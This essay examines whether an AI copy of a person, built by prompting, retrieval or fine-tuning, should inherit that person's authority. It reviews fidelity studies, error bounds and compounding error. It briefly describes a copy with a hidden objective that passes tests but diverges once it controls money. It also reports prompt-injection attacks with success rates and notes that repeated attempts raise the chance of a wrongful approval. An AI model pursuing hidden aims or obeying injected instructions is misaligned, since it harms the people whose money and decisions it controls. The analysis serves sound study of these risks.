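# Does behavioral fidelity to a person justify granting their AI copy that person's authority?

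## What does it mean to give an AI copy a person's authority?

An AI copy is an AI system built to answer and act as a particular person would. The original is the person it imitates. Vendors sell such systems as "digital twins" or "clones", and philosophers who write about them call them "digital duplicates". Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made copies cheap to build, and executives, professors and job seekers now use them. Most of these copies only talk, but some people may want them to sign, spend, consent, vote or give orders in the original's place. To do so, a copy would need authority, a recognized power to make decisions that bind a person or that others must act on. The question is whether a copy's close resemblance to the original is a good reason to give it that power.

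Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, used Claude to build an AI copy of himself as a writing assistant. According to The Star's *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026), he fed it his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, and called it the "Jeremy Allaire skill". He thought it captured his way of thinking so well that he opened it to Circle's more than 1,000 employees, who can discuss matters with it before bringing them to him.

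Suppose that Circle also let the bot approve budgets, and a team lead asks it for $200,000 to build a new product. Currently, the bot might answer that the plan is sound and worth the money, and the team lead would go to Allaire better prepared. If the bot could approve budgets, the same answer would release the money. The finance department would pay, a supplier would start work, and some other team would go without. If Allaire disagreed, he would have to reverse a decision already in effect instead of simply saying no. The power to approve changes only what other people must do when they read the bot's answer, so a test of how well the bot imitates Allaire would not detect the change.

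### How copies are made

Most copies so far are general-purpose language models that are given a person's records before they answer. The simplest method is to put the records in the prompt, the text a model receives with each question. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known examples. Park and colleagues gave the model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each person, and Toubia and colleagues gave it the raw text of each person's answers to a 500-question survey. When the records are too long for a prompt, builders add a retrieval system that searches them for each question and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. Wellyanto and colleagues built a copy of one of themselves this way, from ten years of private messages.

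The Japanese bank SMBC used prompts and retrieval to build its "AI CEO", a copy of the group's chief executive, Toru Nakashima. According to SMBC Group's *Inside SMBC's AI CEO and Beyond*, the archive it retrieves from has five parts: Nakashima's past statements, the impressions of about 20 fellow executives, the bank's history, Nakashima's remarks at management meetings, and material meant to capture his wit. Tomoya Hasebe, the executive who led the project, has dealt with Nakashima for 20 years. He decides what to extract from the meeting transcripts and what Nakashima meant by it, so the copy partly reflects Hasebe's view of Nakashima.

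In fine-tuning, by contrast, the builder trains the model further on the person's own words, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its outputs. This is a form of imitation learning, which trains a system to predict and reproduce what a demonstrator does. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) applied it to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, using transcripts of a person's conversations marked with the timing and rhythm of speech. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), however, two fine-tuned models captured less of what set each person apart than the same models did without fine-tuning. Wellyanto and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning was better at capturing a person's everyday chat style and retrieval was better at capturing their opinions and preferences.

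The information a copy has about a person depends on how it was built. A prompted copy has only the records in its prompt. A copy with retrieval has whatever its search finds, which can be less than its builder supposes. In *Be careful, Karen*, Sadki describes an evening spent copying Karen Watkins, the president of a foundation's board. The copy's first answer contained four false statements because it had never opened the folder that held the foundation's meeting records. A fine-tuned copy carries traces of the records in its weights, but it cannot reliably identify the record behind an answer. In all these cases, a general model trained on many other people's writing fills in whatever the records leave out. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) therefore calls every such copy a "lossy representation" of the person.

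To make a brain emulation, which remains hypothetical, engineers would scan a person's brain in enough detail to simulate its workings on a computer. If the scan and the simulation were good enough, the emulation would have the memories, habits and intentions that the person had when she was scanned, including those she never wrote down or told anyone. It would have no memory of what happened to her afterwards. Some arguments that look weak for a chatbot with a folder of transcripts look much stronger for an emulation.

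Philosophers have defined a digital duplicate as a partial and at least semi-autonomous digital recreation of a real person. "Partial" means that it recreates some of the person's attributes, such as her voice or style of reasoning, but not others. "Semi-autonomous" means that it can act without a human controlling each step, unlike a video game character whose player controls every move. Authority becomes a problem because the duplicate can act this way. If an operator controlled every step, the actions would plainly be the operator's.

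An assistant that knows its user's tastes is different from a copy of that user. Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish "personalized" agents, which are tools fitted to a user, from "personal" agents, which replicate the user. Meta is building both kinds. The Next Web's *Meta is building an AI version of Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that the company is training an animated copy of Zuckerberg on his mannerisms, tone and strategic thinking, so that its 79,000 employees can talk to it, and is separately building a "CEO agent", an assistant that finds information for him.

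### Behavioral fidelity

Behavioral fidelity is how closely a copy's outputs match what the original says or does in the same situations. The copy has to match that particular person, because a set of copies can reproduce a population's average answers and still get the individuals wrong. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) show why with a thought experiment in which they randomly shuffle a set of simulated answers that fits the population perfectly among the people. The averages stay the same, but no answer now has anything to do with the person it is supposed to come from.

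There are also different kinds of fidelity. The benchmark *TwinVoice* (2025) separates "mindset coherence", roughly thinking as the person does, from "linguistic expression", which covers vocabulary, tone and sentence structure. A copy of Allaire could match his prose without choosing the projects he would fund, or the reverse. For budgets, the choice of projects matters more, but an employee would notice the prose first. What a person tells an interviewer about risk also may not match what she does with the company's money, and a copy built from interviews has learned only what she said.

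A high score for behavioral fidelity also doesn't establish what a copy is fit to do. Wang and colleagues examined whether copies could replace some of the human answers in a scientific study without compromising its conclusions, and found that behavioral fidelity was neither necessary nor sufficient. They were concerned with statistics, but signing on a person's behalf is also a specific use with its own requirements.

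### Four things a copy may be given

The least authority a copy can have is a voice. It may say to other people what the original would say, but nobody has to act on what it says. According to Fast Company's *Meet DaraAI* (2026), Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said on a podcast that some of his teams had built a "Dara AI" and rehearse their presentations with it before presenting to him. He learned of it from a member of his team, so a copy can acquire a voice without the original having granted one. Stoller's *Your next job candidate might send an AI twin* (2026) describes TwinCafe, a platform where job seekers can make copies of themselves by uploading a résumé, a LinkedIn profile and work samples. A recruiter, or one day the recruiter's own AI agent, questions the copy about gaps and career changes before meeting the candidate.

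Advisory weight goes further because it gives people a reason to let the copy's answers influence what they do. SMBC's employees upload their slides and get blunt criticism back. The Block's *Coinbase tests AI agents that offer high-level feedback to staff* (2026) reports that staff at the crypto exchange can consult "Fred" and "Balaji", which the company modeled on two former executives. Outside business, Landymore's *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (2026) describes a mother whose copy, with her personality and values, is there to advise her 15-year-old son while she is away. The weight comes largely from whom the copy sounds like. Sadki's copy of Watkins stated that a document still awaited her signature, four weeks after the matter had closed. The same stale list in a search engine would have been a nuisance, but Sadki judged the copy's mistake "a different problem"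 because it came in the voice of the person who signs things.

Power to bind the original means that the copy's act counts as hers. If it accepts an offer or gives consent, she has done so, and if it promises to pay, she owes the money. A TwinCafe copy that explains a career break has a voice, but it would need power to bind before it could agree to a salary. The technical means already exist. Coinbase's "Agentic Wallets" let AI agents hold funds, send payments and trade, whether or not the agents resemble anyone.

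Allaire's say over budgets is another kind of authority, because the money is Circle's. He decides how to spend it as chief executive, and his decisions mostly affect other people. Such power over others comes with an office or a role, such as a judge's power over the parties to a case or a parent's over a child. When the mother's copy suggests to her son how to handle a quarrel, it is giving advice. If it could decide whether he may stay out overnight, it would be exercising her power over him, and he would have to live with the decision of a copy he never chose.

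Companies already sell AI systems that have something like this last power but don't copy a person. HelloTwin markets a "Digital Authority" that models a business function such as finance or sales. By the company's account in Dotson (2026), *HelloTwin launches 'Digital Authority' to bring governed AI agents to the enterprise*, it holds a mandate, directs people and AI agents within set limits and owns the result. A system can therefore have either fidelity or authority without the other, and anyone who wants to infer authority from fidelity needs an argument.

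### The inference and its three routes

Sadki put that argument to the copy of Watkins as a test. The request was for an email to the rest of the board, in her voice and with her sign-off, stating that she had reviewed a proposal and supported it. She was traveling, the prompt ran, and "She would approve anyway." The copy declined, on the ground that the board would be reading an approval that did not exist. Spelled out, the reasoning that Sadki offered it goes as follows:

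1. Wherever anyone has compared them, the copy's outputs closely match what the original says or does.
2. The match will hold in the situations where the copy would use the authority.
3. So in those situations the copy would decide as the original would.
4. The original has the authority to decide in those situations.
5. If a system would decide as the holder of an authority would, it may use that authority in the holder's place.
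6. So the copy may use the original's authority.

Measurement can support premise 1, but premise 2 is a prediction that goes beyond the measurements. Premise 4 is usually easy to check, though it can fail. Fred Ehrsam stopped being Coinbase's president in 2017, so even a perfect AI "Fred" would copy a man who has no presidential authority to grant. The argument depends mostly on premise 5. A chief of staff who has worked with an executive for twenty years may be able to predict nearly all her decisions, but still has to bring her the papers to sign. Anyone who accepts premise 5 for a copy must explain why the copy should be treated differently from the chief of staff, and there are three possible explanations.

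On the identity route, the copy may use her authority because it *is* her, so nobody has to grant it. This requires that whatever makes someone the same person over time is something a copy can have. A common candidate is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character that link a person at one time to a person at another. Matching behavior must also be good evidence that the copy has it, and authority must follow the person even when two claimants are running at once and disagree about a budget. People who sell copies do not always claim that a copy is the person. Dara Ladjevardian, whose company Delphi makes copies, calls a copy a "new kind of artefact of your mind", in the way that a book is, in a New York Times article republished by The Star.

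On the trust route, the copy is not her, but we should trust it with these decisions because we trust her and it decides as she does. This works only if we trust her because of how she decides, and not because of something the copy lacks, such as having to answer for the outcome. The copy must also continue to match her under distribution shift, when the situations it meets in use differ from those in which it was tested. Finally, it must have no hidden objective, meaning an aim that shapes its outputs but doesn't show in ordinary tests. A copy with such an aim could match her in every test and diverge only once it had real money to spend.

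On the representation route, the copy speaks for her, as a lawyer or a delegate might. The word "represent" has two senses that are easily confused. A portrait represents its sitter by resembling her, while a lawyer represents a client by acting for her, whether or not they are alike. This route requires that resembling her makes the copy her representative, or at least helps to. If resemblance is not enough, something else has to make the copy her representative, most obviously her decision to appoint it and her ability to dismiss it. The people it deals with, such as the board that reads the email, would also need grounds for taking its word as hers. And the decision must be one that a person can delegate, which is far from obvious for a vote.

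If they worked, the three routes would give a copy different amounts of authority. A copy that is the original person would have all her authority, including that of her office. A copy whose authority rests on trust in her would have authority only where people trust her, and they may trust a given executive a great deal on product strategy but hardly at all on payroll. A copy that represents her would have only the authority she is free to delegate. Allaire could perhaps let a copy make his private purchases without anyone else's agreement, but he would presumably need Circle's agreement to let it approve Circle's budgets.

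## How closely do AI copies match the people they copy?

Researchers usually test premise 1, the claim of a close match, by giving a person and her copy the same questions and comparing the answers. Some report a match of 85% or more, while others report a weak correlation of about 0.20. Both figures can be correct, even for the same copies, because they measure different things.

### How researchers score a match

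The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of questions on which the copy and the person give the same answer. On rating scales, researchers usually give partial credit for close answers. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her copy answers 6, the copy is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 0.833.

Raw agreement can be high even when a copy contains no information about the person. If 80% of people answer yes to a question, a "copy" that says yes for everyone will match those 80% and be wrong about the other 20%.

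When people answer the same questions two weeks apart, they change some of their answers, perhaps because they misread a question or never had a firm view. A copy can hardly match a person better than she matches herself, so many researchers report normalized accuracy, which is the copy's rate of agreement with her divided by her rate of agreement with her own earlier answers. If a copy agrees with her on 69% of the questions and she agrees with herself on 81%, its normalized accuracy is 69/81, or 85%, even though it answers 31% of the questions differently from her.

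A copy that always says yes can still score high after normalizing. If the people in that example repeat their own answers 90% of the time, the copy's normalized accuracy is 89%. If they instead had no settled view, and each said yes with a probability of 80% every time, they would agree with themselves only 68% of the time, and the same copy would score 118%.

Correlation across people is calculated separately for each question. It is high when people who gave higher answers also have copies that gave higher answers. A perfect correlation is 1, and 0 means no relation. If every copy says yes, the copies get no credit on this measure, because their answers don't vary. But correlation misses other errors. If every copy answered exactly two points too high, the correlation would be perfect even though every answer was wrong.

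The last measure is a copy's gain over a baseline, which is a predictor with no information about the individual. The baseline may be random answers, the average answer of other people, or the same language model without the person's records. If 80% of people say yes to a question, always guessing yes is right 80% of the time, so copies that match their originals 84% of the time have a gain of four points. For authority, this gain matters more than raw agreement. If Allaire's copy approves only the budgets that almost any chief executive would approve, a model with no information about him would do the same, so the match is no reason to treat the copy as *his* stand-in.

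### Copies built from interviews

The best-known figure, 85%, comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for two hours each, and the researchers built the copies from the transcripts, which averaged about 6,500 words. The participants and the copies took the same tests, and the participants took them again two weeks later.

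One test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on subjects such as religion, race relations and public policy. The copies chose the participant's answer 68.85% of the time, and the participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the 85%. Copies built only from a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71% on the same measure, so the interview added about 14 points. The copies matched participants less closely in five economic games, in which people decide how much money to keep, share or entrust to someone else. The normalized correlation was 0.66, and the interview did not reduce the copies' errors.

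In 2026 Park and colleagues released a new version, retitled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, with copies that ran on Claude Opus 5.5. They dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled questions in the interview. They also reported a baseline of 59.3%, the score from predicting the most common answer for everyone. Demographic copies scored only 60.4%. Interview copies scored 69.4%, and copies with both the interview and the person's survey answers scored 72.8%. The participants themselves scored 79.5%.

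Giving everyone the most common answer would earn a normalized accuracy of about 75%, so most of the 85% score requires no knowledge of the person. The copies still improve on that baseline. About 20 points separate the most common answer from people's own consistency, and the interview copies close half of that gap, while the combined copies close two-thirds. The combined copies had an advantage because their prompts included the person's answers to the rest of the same survey. Three of the researchers have founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behavior, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

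### The funhouse mirrors

The weakest results come from copies of 2,058 Americans, built from their answers to a survey that Toubia and colleagues published as the Twin-2K-500 dataset. The survey covered background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. The copies did well at first. Wang and colleagues report that they were 71.7% accurate, or 87.7% of the rate at which people matched their own answers, but reproduced only about half of the behavioral effects that the researchers looked for.

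In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited people from the same panel to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing a person was to share an article or apply for a certain job. The researchers put each person's earlier answers into GPT-4.1's prompt and asked it the new questions. They also ran the model with less information about the person, or none.

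| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model five hundred of a person's answers raised its accuracy by 1.4 points over a model with no information about the person, and the small difference from the demographic copies could be due to chance. The correlation improved more, but Peng and colleagues compare even the best figure to the weak correlation between height and intelligence.

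The researchers use a small example to show how correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have, and they answer 2 and 4. Demographic copies might answer 3 for both, while full copies might answer 3 and 5. Every copy is off by one point, but the full copies rank the two people correctly. That ranking is useful to a marketer who wants to know which customers are more likely to buy. It is much less useful to a supplier who has a contract with one person and needs to know what she would decide, not how she compares with other people.

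Peng and colleagues also identified five ways in which the copies distorted people, including these three. First, the copies' answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the model's default answer than to the person's own. Second, the copies relied on stereotypes, in that their answers were even closer to those of the demographic copies. Third, the copies were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

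The fourth distortion was ideological. The copies expressed more trust in other people than their originals did, and more comfort with technology, including algorithms that screen job applicants. The fifth was hyper-rationality. The copies showed knowledge their originals lacked and avoided mistakes their originals made. In famous experiments, however, the copies sometimes showed the expected human bias, probably because the model's training text described it.

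Peng and colleagues tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any setup was 0.232. They also trained a conventional statistical model on the same records and up to 650 other participants' answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. So the records are part of the problem, because five hundred answers about a person's personality and preferences contain limited information about what she will say on an unrelated subject.

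Park's 2026 results suggest that better records can correct some of this. His demographic copies also had the first distortion, matching a generic model's answers 75% of the time and the person's only 61%. Copies with interviews and survey answers matched the generic model 64% of the time and the person 73%. Hyper-rationality did not decrease.

### What a good average can hide

*Item-Mean Surrogates* compares the copies with a stricter baseline, the average answer that other people gave to the same question. In four datasets, including Twin-2K-500 and the data from Peng's studies, this average predicted people's answers better than the copies did, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison is a little unfair to the copies, because the baseline requires other people's answers to the same question, which nobody would have for a new budget request. But it shows that a copy can score high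 without capturing what sets the person apart.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* compared the answers that Twin-2K-500 participants gave to the same questions about four weeks apart. Of the variation in how people departed from the average, 61% was stable and 39% was noise, such as carelessness or mood. Most of the stable part concerned particular questions, not a general tendency to answer high or low. For example, an executive might approve requests about as often as her peers do but always refuse to pay for conferences. The copies recovered about a tenth of this question-specific signal, while a person's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

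An average can also hide which people a copy gets wrong. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them answer a personality questionnaire as each person. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50. Random draws from the general population had an average error of 0.68, so GPT-4 seemed to have learned something from the posts. But its average error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of the users and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The median user in this sample scored 4.25, so a model that rates everyone as fairly open will be right about most of them. Two of the other models had an average error of only 0.47 when they were given no posts.

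Di Cursi and colleagues conclude that low average error "is not, by itself, evidence of individualized behavior." Their sample was small and their models are old, so the exact errors may not hold for current systems. Still, *Item-Mean Surrogates* finds the same pull toward the average with newer models and thousands of people. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give a copy authority. People often want a particular person to decide because her judgment differs from everyone else's, and the copies capture that difference worst.

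### Why the results seem to conflict

The results conflict partly because the two studies score answers differently. Park's 68.85% counts only exact matches, on questions where random answers would be right 27% of the time. Peng's 0.748 includes partial credit, and random answers would score 0.629. Peng's figure is higher but is a much smaller improvement on chance.

Studies also calculate correlation in two ways. Park and colleagues calculated it across questions for each person, and Peng and colleagues across people for each question. The first kind can be high even for a copy with no personal information, because nearly everyone gives high answers to some questions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports both kinds for the same copies, built from the Twin-2K-500 records with newer models. Accuracy was 68% to 72%, similar to what Toubia and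 colleagues had found. The correlations across questions were medium to large. The correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than random answers would produce.

Differences in the questions explain much of the rest. *Synthetic Personalities* built copies of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed German households since 1984, and tested them on 183 questions from the same survey that the copies had not seen. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.59, three times Peng's figure by the same kind of calculation. In the setup where the researchers checked, the personal records added 10.8 points over an empty prompt, compared with Peng's 1.4. But most of the questions were about circumstances such as work, housing, income and migration, and fewer than 4% were about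 attitudes, values or personality. A model that has read about someone's job and household can infer a good deal more about her circumstances, but predicting what she would choose is a different task.

A copy's accuracy therefore seems to depend heavily on how similar the test questions are to its records. Copies do well when the questions resemble those in their records, as in the German panel or Park's combined copies, and much worse when the subject is new, as in Peng's studies. If a copy of an executive scored well on questions drawn from her old memos, Circle would learn little about how closely it would match her on a request unlike any she has written about.

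### Sounding like a person and judging like her

Some tests measure whether people can tell a copy from its original. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes the best-known example, in which Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and collected four answers to each from the model. Readers then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. Twenty-five experts on his work chose correctly 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people with no background in philosophy did little better than chance.

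So the model could often produce an answer that even specialists took for Dennett's. But an expert could make that mistake about an answer defending a position Dennett would have rejected that day, as long as it was the sort of thing he might write. Neither the test nor any of the scores above measures whether a copy reached its answer for the person's own reasons.

*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice and judgment separately. The study used recordings of video calls in which strangers talked for at least 25 minutes and then rated how much they liked each other. The researchers built copies of 710 people from their other calls, had each pair's copies talk, and asked each copy how much it liked its partner. The simulated conversations contained useful information. Averaged over each pair, the copies' ratings correlated at 0.277 with how much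 the real people liked each other, and the same model reached only 0.321 when it read the real conversation.

The copies were much worse at standing in for a particular person. They identified which of the two people liked the other more in only 53% to 54% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Predictions based on a person's average rating of earlier partners did slightly better, at 56%. The copies also gave lower ratings than people did, about 4.4 out of 7 compared with 6.0. Ye and colleagues then trained copies to speak more like their originals, but the predictions did not improve in the main test. They got worse in a follow-up, partly because the retrained copies kept repeating whole sentences.

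Among the abilities that the benchmark *TwinVoice* measures, models were best at matching a person's vocabulary and opinions, and worst at matching her tone and recalling what she had said before. These results don't divide neatly between style and substance. A copy can share someone's opinions and still forget a promise she made last month, which matters if it is to keep her commitments.

### Which choices copies match best and worst

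Copies seem to match people best on the facts of their lives and on broad personality traits. Park's combined copies reached a correlation of 0.86 with people's scores on five major personality traits, while people's own scores two weeks apart correlated at 0.95. Copies sometimes predict people's views on public policy too. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, the copies captured far more of what was distinctive about people on ten policy questions than on 29 questions on other topics, even though people's answers were about as distinctive in both sets. But Peng and colleagues found below-average correlations on political outcomes. Correlations were also lower on questions where one answer looked more respectable than the others, and the copies tended to give that answer.

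AI copies match people poorly where people depart from textbook rationality. Zhang and Ma tested copies on 16 classic effects from the psychology of judgment, and the models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. In one scenario about a vaccine, roughly 45% of people typically refuse, because harm from the vaccine feels worse to them than harm from the disease. The copies refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. Even if the copies chose better, a copy that accepts a vaccine the person would have refused has not made that person's decision, so this result does not support granting copies authority on the basis of likeness.

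Very few of the tests involve choices with real consequences. Most cover what a person believes, how she sees herself or what she would do in a hypothetical case. (Studies of how well others predict patients' medical choices form a separate literature.) Even among studies of survey answers, few check the predictions closely for each individual. *Item-Mean Surrogates* reviewed 52 empirical papers that used predicted survey answers and found that only six compared them with each participant's own answers across several questions.

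Park's economic games are an exception, because participants could earn a bonus of up to $10 depending on their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the copies' choices differed from the participants' by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, whether the copies were given a two-hour interview or only a few demographic facts. Predicting that everyone would choose like the average participant did about as well (0.28), and random choices did worse (0.39). When the participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value and how they see themselves, but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. None of these studies compared a copy with someone who was spending a company's money.

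## Does a good match on tested decisions predict the untested ones?

Suppose Allaire had a far better copy than any of those. Over a year, Circle sends 300 budget requests to both him and the copy, and the copy gives his answer every time. Premise 1, the claim of a close match, would then be about as well supported as it could be. Premise 2, that the match will hold where the copy uses the authority, would still need an argument, because Circle wants the copy to decide new requests.

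### What a perfect score leaves open

The 300 requests are a sample. If the copy would answer a share p of all requests differently from Allaire, its chance of matching him on all 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 4.9% if the copy differs from him on 1% of requests, and 22% if it differs on 0.5%. A perfect score is therefore good evidence against a mismatch rate above 1%, but weak evidence against a rate of 0.5%.

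Statisticians set the 95% upper bound at the mismatch rate that would give a perfect score only a 5% chance. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is that rate and n is the number of tests, to get p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 300 tests, the bound is 0.99%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n unless n is small. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If none of 300 patients had liver damage, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100.

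The rule also works for subgroups, but the bound is looser because they contain fewer requests. If only 12 of the 300 requests were for more than $100,000 and the copy matched the person on all 12, the upper bound on the mismatch rate for large requests would still be 22%.

All these bounds assume that the test requests and the requests the copy meets in use are drawn at random from the same mix. If the mix changes (distribution shift), the 300 tests put no limit on the mismatch rate in use, however well the copy did on them.

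### How authority changes the requests

Giving the copy authority is itself likely to cause a distribution shift. One reason is that the decisions for which a chief executive's authority matters most are rare and expensive. A year of testing may include no lawsuit, no bank failure and no offer to buy the company, and Allaire's records may contain few examples either. (A simple count of mismatches also treats a wrong $5 million as no worse than a wrong $500.)

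Another reason is that people adapt their requests to whoever decides them. Nobody gained anything by fooling the copy during the test, but a team lead who wants $200,000 would. Uber's teams already rehearse with the "Dara AI". If the copy could release money, teams would use these rehearsals to search for wording it approves, and the approved requests would include a large share of those on which the copy is wrong.

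Prompt injection is an extreme form of tailoring. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping that a model will read and follow them. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, one such attack on the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Someone who had only the coding result would have estimated, by the rule of three, a success rate below 1.5%.

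Newer models resist these attacks much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the later Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the success rate, but only for attacks like those in the test. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts. The same rule would put its attackers' success rate below 0.05%, but Willison still warns that "someone with a more sophisticated approach" might get through.

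### Asking again and again

Even if the mix of requests stayed the same, the copy might answer far more of them than Allaire ever could. Suppose a team lead has a plan he would reject, and the copy has a 1% chance of approving it each time she asks. If she asks 100 times and the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so she has a 63% chance of getting at least one yes. With 300 attempts, her chance is 95%. The rule of three rests on the same calculation. A perfect score on 300 requests cannot rule out an error rate of just under 1%, and at that rate there is about a 95% chance of at least one error in another 300 requests.

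Real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%. A copy of Allaire may likewise refuse a plan for a stable reason that no rewording will overcome. A success rate that looks small for one attempt can still become large over many, though the 63% figure is not a forecast for every plan.

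People can pester Allaire too, but he remembers the last time they asked and may think less of them for asking again. A copy that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones treats every request as new. Its builder could reduce the problem by checking new requests against a shared log of old ones.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) treat a large number of requests as a risk in itself, separate from distribution shift. They estimate each request's chance of producing a bad output by running it through a model many times, then use the riskiest requests in a small test to predict how risky the worst ones in a much larger set will be. From 900 requests they forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Circle could use the method to find requests that its copy usually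 refuses but occasionally approves. But the forecasts assume that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones, so they don't cover requests from a team lead who has learned how to word them to get the copy's approval.

### How errors compound

Many of an executive's decisions also depend on earlier ones. If the copy approves a product that Allaire would have rejected, it will later have to decide whether to hire staff for the product, sign a supplier and rescue the project when it falls behind. His records offer little guidance on these decisions, because he would have rejected the product before they came up.

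A system that learns to drive from a good driver's recordings may drift slightly toward the edge of the road. The good driver was never there, so the recordings don't show how to steer back, and the system drifts further. Researchers in imitation learning call this compounding error. Suppose a task has T steps, each wrong step adds a penalty of at most 1, and the imitator's average error rate is ε in the situations the demonstrator gets into. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves that the imitator's total penalty can then exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε.

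The T² comes from multiplying the chance that the imitator leaves the demonstrator's path by the number of errors that can follow. Over T steps, the chance of leaving is at most Tε. Once the imitator has left, it may be wrong at every remaining step, for at most T errors.

Over 100 steps with an error rate of 1%, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε, or one, if mistakes were independent and did not spread. The bound is T²ε, or 100, which allows every step to be wrong. That happens if the imitator always errs at the first step and never recovers, since one error in 100 steps is still an average of 1%. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a less extreme example, in which a system predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes for the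 same number of steps and error rate.

Errors compound when the imitator cannrecover from them. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to an "inability to get back on track". If Circle reviewed every product each quarter and closed the weak ones, one bad approval would do limited damage. Ross and colleagues propose a training remedy called DAgger. The imitator acts, the demonstrator marks what she would have done in the situations it reached, and the imitator trains again with those answers added. To train his copy this way, Allaire would have to keep answering questions about situations he would not have created, which would use up some of the time the copy was supposed to save him.

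*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later proved that an imitator can avoid quadratic growth even without such help, if it can represent exactly how the demonstrator decides and is trained with the logarithmic loss, the standard measure for language models. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, imitators did no worse on longer runs. But *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) found that errors can again grow with the length of the run when the imitator cannot represent the demonstrator exactly. In the worst case, no training method that scores a model one step at a time avoids this.

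Copies of people seem closer to the second case. If Allaire turns down a supplier because of something its founder told him at dinner, and nobody wrote it down, a system given only the written record cannot represent how he decided. Most copies also rely on prompts and retrieval, so the guarantee for a well-trained imitator does not apply to them.

### Predicting a choice and acting alone

Tests of copies rarely reveal compounding errors, because the copy usually doesn't build on its own earlier answers. In a prediction test, the model sees what a person has done so far and predicts her next choice. Her real choice then goes into the history, even if the prediction was wrong. When a model runs freely, its own choices go into the history instead. A copy that uses a person's authority would run freely much of the time, and if its approvals went into the archive it searches, it would later retrieve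 them alongside hers.

A model can predict a person's next choice well from her previous ones but still choose differently from her when it plays by itself. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, and halfway through, the better machine becomes the worse one. A model that always predicts she will repeat her last choice will be right most of the time, because she switches only occasionally. If the same model plays by itself, it picks one machine and never switches.

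*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested a model called Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, Meta's open language model, on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments, so it is not a copy of any one person. On people whose data they had held back from training, Centaur gave the choice each person made a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama. It also predicted choices better than specialized psychological models in all but one experiment.

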